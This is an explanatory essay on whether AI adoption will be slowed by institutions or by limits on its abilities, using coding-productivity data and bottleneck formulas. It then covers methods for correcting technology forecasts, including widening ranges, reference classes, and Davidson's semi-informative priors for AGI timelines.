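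Researchers measured coding activity by commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But developers with all these tools started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software, according to MIT Sloan.

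One explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}$$

The denominator is the fraction of the original time that the job now takes. Suppose a program used to take ten weeks, eight for coding and two for deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes 0.8 weeks and the rest still takes two. The whole job then takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before.

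| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

In the coding results, commits rose to 2.8 times their former number and releases to 1.3 times. If we treat these as the speedups in coding and in the whole release process, then by the formula coding was about 36 per cent of the work of releasing software, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. These figures are rough, because developers may make smaller commits when they use AI, or start projects that they never meant to release.

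Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They put it at 0.25 for AI and human effort. If AI became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 2.5 per cent more AI for each unit of human effort. The standard formula for output with this elasticity, giving AI effort A and human effort H equal weight, is

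$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If A and H both start at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort then limits output. The equal weights are invented, but with any weights an elasticity this low limits what more AI can achieve alone. That limit could rise if AI learned to do the human part of the work.

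In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. People have only so many hours to use apps. The extra apps may still have been useful, since a better app can take users from a worse one without raising the total.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect on coding itself. They trained a program to recognise code written by AI and applied it to over 30 million commits. They estimated that in the United States, AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions (short sections of a program) in the programming language Python. According to the summary of their data, this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent. The two studies used different measures, and the developers in them probably used different tools, so the 180 per cent figure is a poor guide to the average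 programmer.

### Could AI get round the bottlenecks?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept that earlier technologies spread slowly but doubt that AI must do the same, partly because AI may help with its own adoption. An AI agent might connect itself to a firm's old databases, write the training manual and answer employees' questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. A small shop could then afford work that once required expensive consultants.

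Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles are mostly not technical. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are obvious, and better software alone would not make the responsible institutions agree on a replacement. They also note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers, including farmers, use AI. That suggests AI could not yet do this work itself in 2025, but it is only weak evidence about later models. The objection they are answering is most convincing for firms that are free to reorganise and least convincing where a change needs a new law.

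A related objection is that firms might be able to take on an AI system that can replace a worker in the same way they hire a person. A firm does not need decades of reorganisation to hire an accountant. It gives her a desk and a password, and she learns the rest from her colleagues. If AI could learn the job that way too, firms could use it without reorganising.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, argues their side. It divides software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argues that AI speeds up the building but that better AI alone will not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two. The essay also examines companies that seemed to be replacing staff with AI. Snap, for example, blamed AI for about 1,000 redundancies, but an activist investor had been demanding cuts. About 150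 of the lost jobs were in various roles in its augmented reality division, whereas AI-driven cuts should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with the 3,000 jobs his company was cutting.

These cases show that firms can exaggerate AI's role in redundancies, but they don't show that AI will never be able to decide and deliver. Google claimed in May 2026 that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues pointed out that nobody outside Google could check the code and that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Someone had to decide what to put in it. But Kapoor and his colleagues accepted the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. Agents' inability to do so was once a strong reason to think that AI could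 not replace a worker.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can. If it cannot do some task, a company could pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. The bottleneck formula shows why this matters so much. If AI can do 95 per cent of a job instantly, people can finish it at most 20 times as fast, but if it can do all of the job, the formula sets no limit. However, the argument assumes that recordings capture the important skills, and it does not tell us when the last few per cent will fall. Some customers may also insist on having a person who is legally responsible.

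Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI is spreading slowly because of what it still cannot do, and that people wrongly blame slow institutions. He argues that an AI as capable as a human employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's documents within minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already done the job well. Companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, since the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Because they spend far less, he thinks today's systems lack something important, above all the ability to learn on the job over months as people do.

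If Patel is right, we can infer little from weak productivity figures about how fast a better system would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they also regard unreliable AI as a major barrier to useful products. But they expect that firms would still need years to change how they work once AI became reliable, while Patel expects firms to rush to use it. Patel's argument from spending shows that current AI is not a full substitute for knowledge workers, but it doesn't show how quickly firms would adopt one.

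### AI research inside the laboratory

AI companies can use AI to improve AI without persuading anyone else to adopt it. The few thousand people who work at the leading companies already know the technology and want it to succeed. Thompson, who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes the fear that AI able to write its own code will set off a cycle of self-improvement. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique on the blog Second Thoughts, asks whether researchers can develop human-level AI in the laboratory alone. If they can, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay its invention.

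Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect AI to take over more of AI research gradually, without one decisive moment. They also say that even a self-improving system would need things it could not get by redesigning itself. A new drug has to be tested on patients, and an economic policy has to be tried in a society. Valuable knowledge may also depend on experience in thousands of workplaces that do not share their data.

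The first reply has become less reassuring. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but if METR is right, AI is already the main reason Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before. This speedup falls short of an unlimited cycle of self-improvement, but even gradual automation could produce large advances within a few years.

The second reply is stronger for medicine and public policy than for software or mathematics, where AI can check much of its own work on a computer. Research also has bottlenecks. Even if AI writes all the code for an experiment, the experiment may still take a month to run. But AI might design experiments that take only a week.

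### Observations that would settle the dispute

Slow institutions and missing abilities should leave different patterns as firms gain experience and AI improves.

| What to observe | If institutions are the main obstacle | If AI's abilities are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep using the same AI model | They gain more from it each year as they reorganise | Their gains soon level off |
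| New firms with no old systems or habits | They gain far more than established firms | They meet much the same limits |
| Equally difficult tasks with strict and light regulation | AI spreads much faster where rules are light | AI spreads at similar speeds |
| The arrival of a much more reliable model | Output rises gradually over years | Output jumps within months |

The coding data already provide a partial answer. Coding activity rose sharply with each new generation of tools, so the tools' abilities had been limiting that part of the work. Releases rose less, and the reason is unclear. Software has few regulatory barriers, so rules probably did not cause the gap. Developers may have needed more time to change how they reviewed and tested code, or AI may have been unable to review and test it well enough. Researchers could find out by following the same developers for two years with the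 same tools. If releases caught up with coding, the gap was due to the time developers needed to adapt.

Current economic figures cannot settle the question. In the spring of 2026, economic growth was still ordinary and American unemployment was below 5 per cent, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but most forecasters who expect rapid change later had not predicted anything different by then.

A clearer test would come if AI companies automated their own research while the rest of the economy was still adapting to older models. Zvi wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued. If such researchers arrived and productivity was still growing at its usual rate five years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the most important point. They would have been badly wrong if unemployment or growth changed dramatically within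 two years.

They have also made one shorter-term prediction. When the forecasters behind *AI 2027* asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". This is too vague to score, but they could make it precise by naming the levels of unemployment, productivity growth and AI use in working hours that would prove them wrong.

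## How far should such a forecast be discounted?

People often have to act on a forecast before its deadline, as when an electricity company must decide whether to build a gas plant or wait for fusion. Many people discount the forecast dates by pushing them back. This is the right correction if the forecaster tends to be too early, but if she is merely too sure, her range of dates should be widened instead, which makes both early and late arrival more likely.

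### Widening the range

Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that a technology will arrive in 5 to 20 years, but such ranges have contained the truth only half the time. Her range is really a 50 per cent range, and to work out how much to widen it, we need to assume a shape for the errors. A common assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, so a technology is equally likely to take twice as long as expected or half as long.

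On that scale the middle of her range is 10 years, because 5 is half of 10 and 20 is twice 10. In a normal distribution, the middle 50 per cent of outcomes lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre and the middle 80 per cent within 1.282. Her range therefore has to be 1.282/0.674, or 1.9, times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, this means raising the factor of 2 to the power of 1.9:

$$\frac{10}{2^{1.9}}\approx 2.7\qquad\qquad 10\times 2^{1.9}\approx 37$$

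The corrected 80 per cent range is about 3 to 37 years.

| Technology arrives within | Chance before widening | Chance after widening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1% | 12% |
| 5 years | 10% | 25% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| 40 years | 99% | 91% |

The middle date has not moved, but the chance of arrival within three years has risen from negligible to about one in eight, the largest change in the first row. Someone who took "these forecasters are overconfident" to mean "it will take longer than they say" would miss that change.

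If the record also shows timing bias, the middle date should move too. Suppose half of past technologies arrived within the stated range, 10 per cent before it and 40 per cent after it. The same method then gives a middle date of 16 years and an 80 per cent range of 5 to 51 years.

The evidence that people's ranges are too narrow is old and fairly consistent. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, cites a 1969 article by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for ranges that should have contained the truth half the time. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the errors varied a lot between people and between questions.

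Another difficulty is that a forecaster who knows about overconfidence may already have widened her range. The post's solution is to write down reasonable limits without aiming for any particular probability, and then make the range about one and a half times as wide. The blogger tried this on the number of yards the American footballer Tom Brady had thrown in his career, widening his first range of 20,000 to 100,000 to 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, so the first range would have been enough, though one success proves little either way.

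The psychologist Jon Baron, whom the blogger consulted, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently. He thought it might help more to change how people produce their ranges. He recalled one approach that asks people for something like a histogram, so that they consider the whole spread of possible values instead of naming two limits.

The corrected range also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. A reader of the post suggested that real errors include far more extreme values than a normal distribution allows. If the errors in the example followed a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the corrected range would be about 1 to 84 years. Both calculations use the same 50 per cent success rate, which doesn't measure how far off the misses were.

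Widening every range by the same amount would also make well-calibrated forecasters' ranges too wide. An article in the magazine Resources reports that when some experts are 90 per cent certain that a range contains the truth, the chance that it does is less than 10 per cent, while other experts' ranges are reliable. It recommends combining experts' ranges and giving more weight to experts who have done well before. The same group can also need different corrections for different subjects. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, participants' 80 per cent ranges needed no widening for AI test scores, but should have been roughly 1.4 times as wide for revenue and public concern.

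Recalibration works best for people who make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Farmer and Lafond could correct their model of technology costs because they had thousands of past forecasts to test. Nobody has such a record for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, so any correction has to rely on forecasts about other subjects.

### Starting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in similar cases instead of the forecaster's own range. Bent Flyvbjerg developed a version of it for large construction projects. The planner collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far their final costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. If half of past railways cost at least 40 per cent more than planned, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40 per cent to the estimate.

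That was the actual figure for railways in guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004. For an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, the guidance recommended adding 57 per cent to the estimate. One early use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had a basic estimate of £255 million and had budgeted about £320 million to allow for surprises. Flyvbjerg's method gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

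The line that Edinburgh opened in 2014 cost £776 million, though it followed a partly different route and so is not an exact test. The method had moved the estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. A reader of the statistics blog recalled that people once expected reference-class forecasting to revolutionise the planning of large projects. The reader pointed to recent British and American failures in military procurement as signs that it had not, but these count against the method only if the planners used it.

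The method suits a project such as ITER better than it suits fusion power as a whole. Records exist of how late many other large, complicated construction projects finished, but nobody has finished developing commercial fusion power. A reference class of only completed technologies would also mislead, because it would leave out those that engineers tried and failed to develop.

### A starting point for human-level AI

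Nobody has built human-level AI yet, but a forecaster can still ask what decades of failure imply. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to work out what someone should believe if they knew how long people had been trying to build AGI and how much effort they had spent, but not how close they were. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

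He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. With 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, that makes one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in the next year would be 1 in 66. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance would be about 20 per cent.

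Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year. He replaced that figure with a first-year chance, p, that the forecaster has to choose. In the version he favoured, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is

$$\frac{1}{n+\frac{1}{p}}$$

If p is 1/300, the chance in 2021 is 1/(64 + 300), or 1 in 364. To find the chance of success by 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the 16 years. Most of the terms cancel:

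$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}\approx 0.958$$

That leaves about a 4 per cent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. This estimate depends heavily on p, and sometimes on the year serious research is assumed to have begun.

| First-year chance, p | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 43% |
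| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson chose p by considering reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but admitted that the choice was highly subjective.

He also tried counting effort instead of years, treating each given percentage increase in research work or computing power as one attempt. He expected both to grow quickly, so this put more attempts before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent when he counted research work and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. Weighing these versions together, and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent.

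By this formula, a long run of failures should do little to discourage someone who never thought the problem was easy. Sixty-four years of failure reduce an initial yearly chance (p) of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364, whereas they reduce an initial chance of 1 in 2 to 1 in 66.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson had already argued that the trials do not have to be real, since the formula is just one way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might need. His argument answers the objection that the trials are unrealistic, but the commenter is right that nobody can observe the first-trial probability, p, and no other choice in the framework affects the result as much.

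A more serious limitation is that an estimate based only on counting years responds only to failure. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036, with p at 1/300, falls from 4 per cent to 2.6 per cent, even though AI has improved enormously since 2021. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for forecasters to adjust for evidence such as this progress, so quoting it as a finished forecast would be a mistake.

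### Asking experts differently

Engineers may know how to make a better solar cell without knowing how a subsidy will affect sales. Savage and colleagues therefore propose an interview process that alternates between technical experts and people who understand adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, they briefed some forecasters on policy, economic and social influences on a technology, and gave others no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges.

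This result is encouraging because experts' ranges have often been too narrow, but it shows only that the briefings made forecasters less certain. Any warning that the future is complicated might have done the same, and the ranges could now be too wide. To show that briefings improve accuracy, researchers would have to wait for the outcomes or use past cases that the forecasters did not know about.

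Experts' estimates also depend on who answers and how researchers put the question. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combined 16 surveys, in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies, and provides evidence that both affect the estimates. Two surveys may therefore give different estimates for the same technology because of how researchers ran them.

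On the short-term questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to about 1. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. In most comparisons, Delphi groups have been more accurate than groups that simply met and talked. But the method has not guaranteed good long-range forecasts. The 1964 RAND report, whose forecasts did badly in Mullins's study, was one of the first large Delphi exercises.

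For technologies with a record of falling costs, a simple trend model is probably a better starting point than an expert's forecast. The models that beat the experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* assumed either that costs fall steadily over time (Moore's law) or that they fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling of production (Wright's law).

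But a trend model cannot predict a new policy, whereas the specialists Savage and colleagues want to consult might. One combination worth testing is for forecasters to start from the trend and then ask those specialists what could speed it up or break it.

Experts can also rate a design's complexity. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* argues that they judge complexity more reliably than future cost. This method still uses a reference class, but engineers decide which one a new technology belongs to.

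### Separate dates for invention and use

Because adoption has often lagged decades behind invention, a single date for "fusion power" can hide two very different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a fusion plant will produce more electricity than it uses by 2040. If one does, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that fusion will supply a tenth of her country's electricity by 2060. If none does, she gives only a 2 per cent chance. Her forecast for widespread use by 2060 is

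$$0.60\times 0.25+0.40\times 0.02\approx 0.16$$

Someone who heard only the first figure might plan for a future that the forecaster thinks unlikely. Separate forecasts also make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a plant works by 2040 but nobody orders another, she was right about the engineering but needs to reconsider her beliefs about customers.

MIT Technology Review's predictions show how demanding a test of widespread use can be. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs that the magazine had predicted and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. The paper calls this much worse than Kahn and Wiener's record, but the comparison is unfair because Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived, which can happen without $10 billion in sales. Ten to 15 years is also a short time for a new technology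 to spread.

Forecasters have better tools for predicting the spread of products already on sale. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* produced up to 72 probabilistic projections for each of eight technologies, including heat pumps and electric cars, in each of 39 countries. The researchers checked the projections by hindcasting, which means using only older data to predict what had since happened. Hindcasting requires a technology that has already begun to spread, so it can't be used to check forecasts of the spread of fusion plants.

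Cost and adoption forecasts also depend on each other. Way and colleagues forecast the cost of solar power, batteries and other technologies for a given amount of deployment, so their method can date cheap batteries only with a separate forecast of how many batteries people will buy. For AI, Murphy and colleagues ask their panel about capabilities, adoption and effects separately, which will eventually show whether the same experts are better at predicting what AI can do than how much people will use it.

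### Which cases count as similar?

A forecaster who starts from similar cases has to decide which cases count as similar, and that choice can determine the answer. For human-level AI, she could push current dates back by citing Simon and Minsky, who expected it too early, or bring them forward by citing the panels that have underestimated AI since 2022. Even within Kahn and Wiener's list, the success rate is much higher if she counts only the innovations in computing and communication. Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a different set of cases.

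Daniel Kokotajlo had once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally to them, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* he concluded that the term was doing more harm than good. People were applying it not only to reference-class forecasting but also to loose analogies, trend extrapolation, and even the dismissal of ideas that sound strange. A weak analogy could then gain the credibility of a method it did not resemble. Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes themselves, but he suggested that people say exactly what they were doing instead of using the term.

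The label can also become an excuse to ignore direct evidence. Someone who refuses to look at recent test results on the grounds that AI forecasts have always been too early has decided beforehand that nothing about the present case could matter. By the same reasoning, the newspaper that doubted flying machines in 1903 could have ignored the Wright brothers' first flight.

Defenders of reference classes reply that detailed arguments are at least as easy to cherry-pick. A founder can always find reasons why her project will avoid the usual delays, and research on the planning fallacy shows that people often disregard their own past delays. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) interviewed some of the best performers among more than 500 people on a forecasting platform about technology and security. All of them began with the general features of a question, such as how often similar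 events happen, before turning to the details. These interviews cannot show that the habit caused their success, since unsuccessful forecasters may share it.

Most of the evidence for the habit also comes from short-term questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 per cent. A typical question was whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. A forecaster could look at many earlier years to see how often such clashes had been fatal, but there is no earlier year in which human-level AI arrived.

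A reference class deserves most weight when it contains many cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Railways come close to that standard, but transformative technologies do not. For those, a forecaster can calculate a probability from each of several classes, publish them all, and then adjust each for direct evidence. Suppose she thinks the progress in AI since 2021 was five times as likely if human-level AI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Davidson's starting estimate of 4 per cent would then rise to about 17 per cent, while 1.5 per cent would rise to 7 and 9 per cent to 33. People who agree completely about the recent evidence could still hold any of these views, and they can find out why only if they state their starting estimates.
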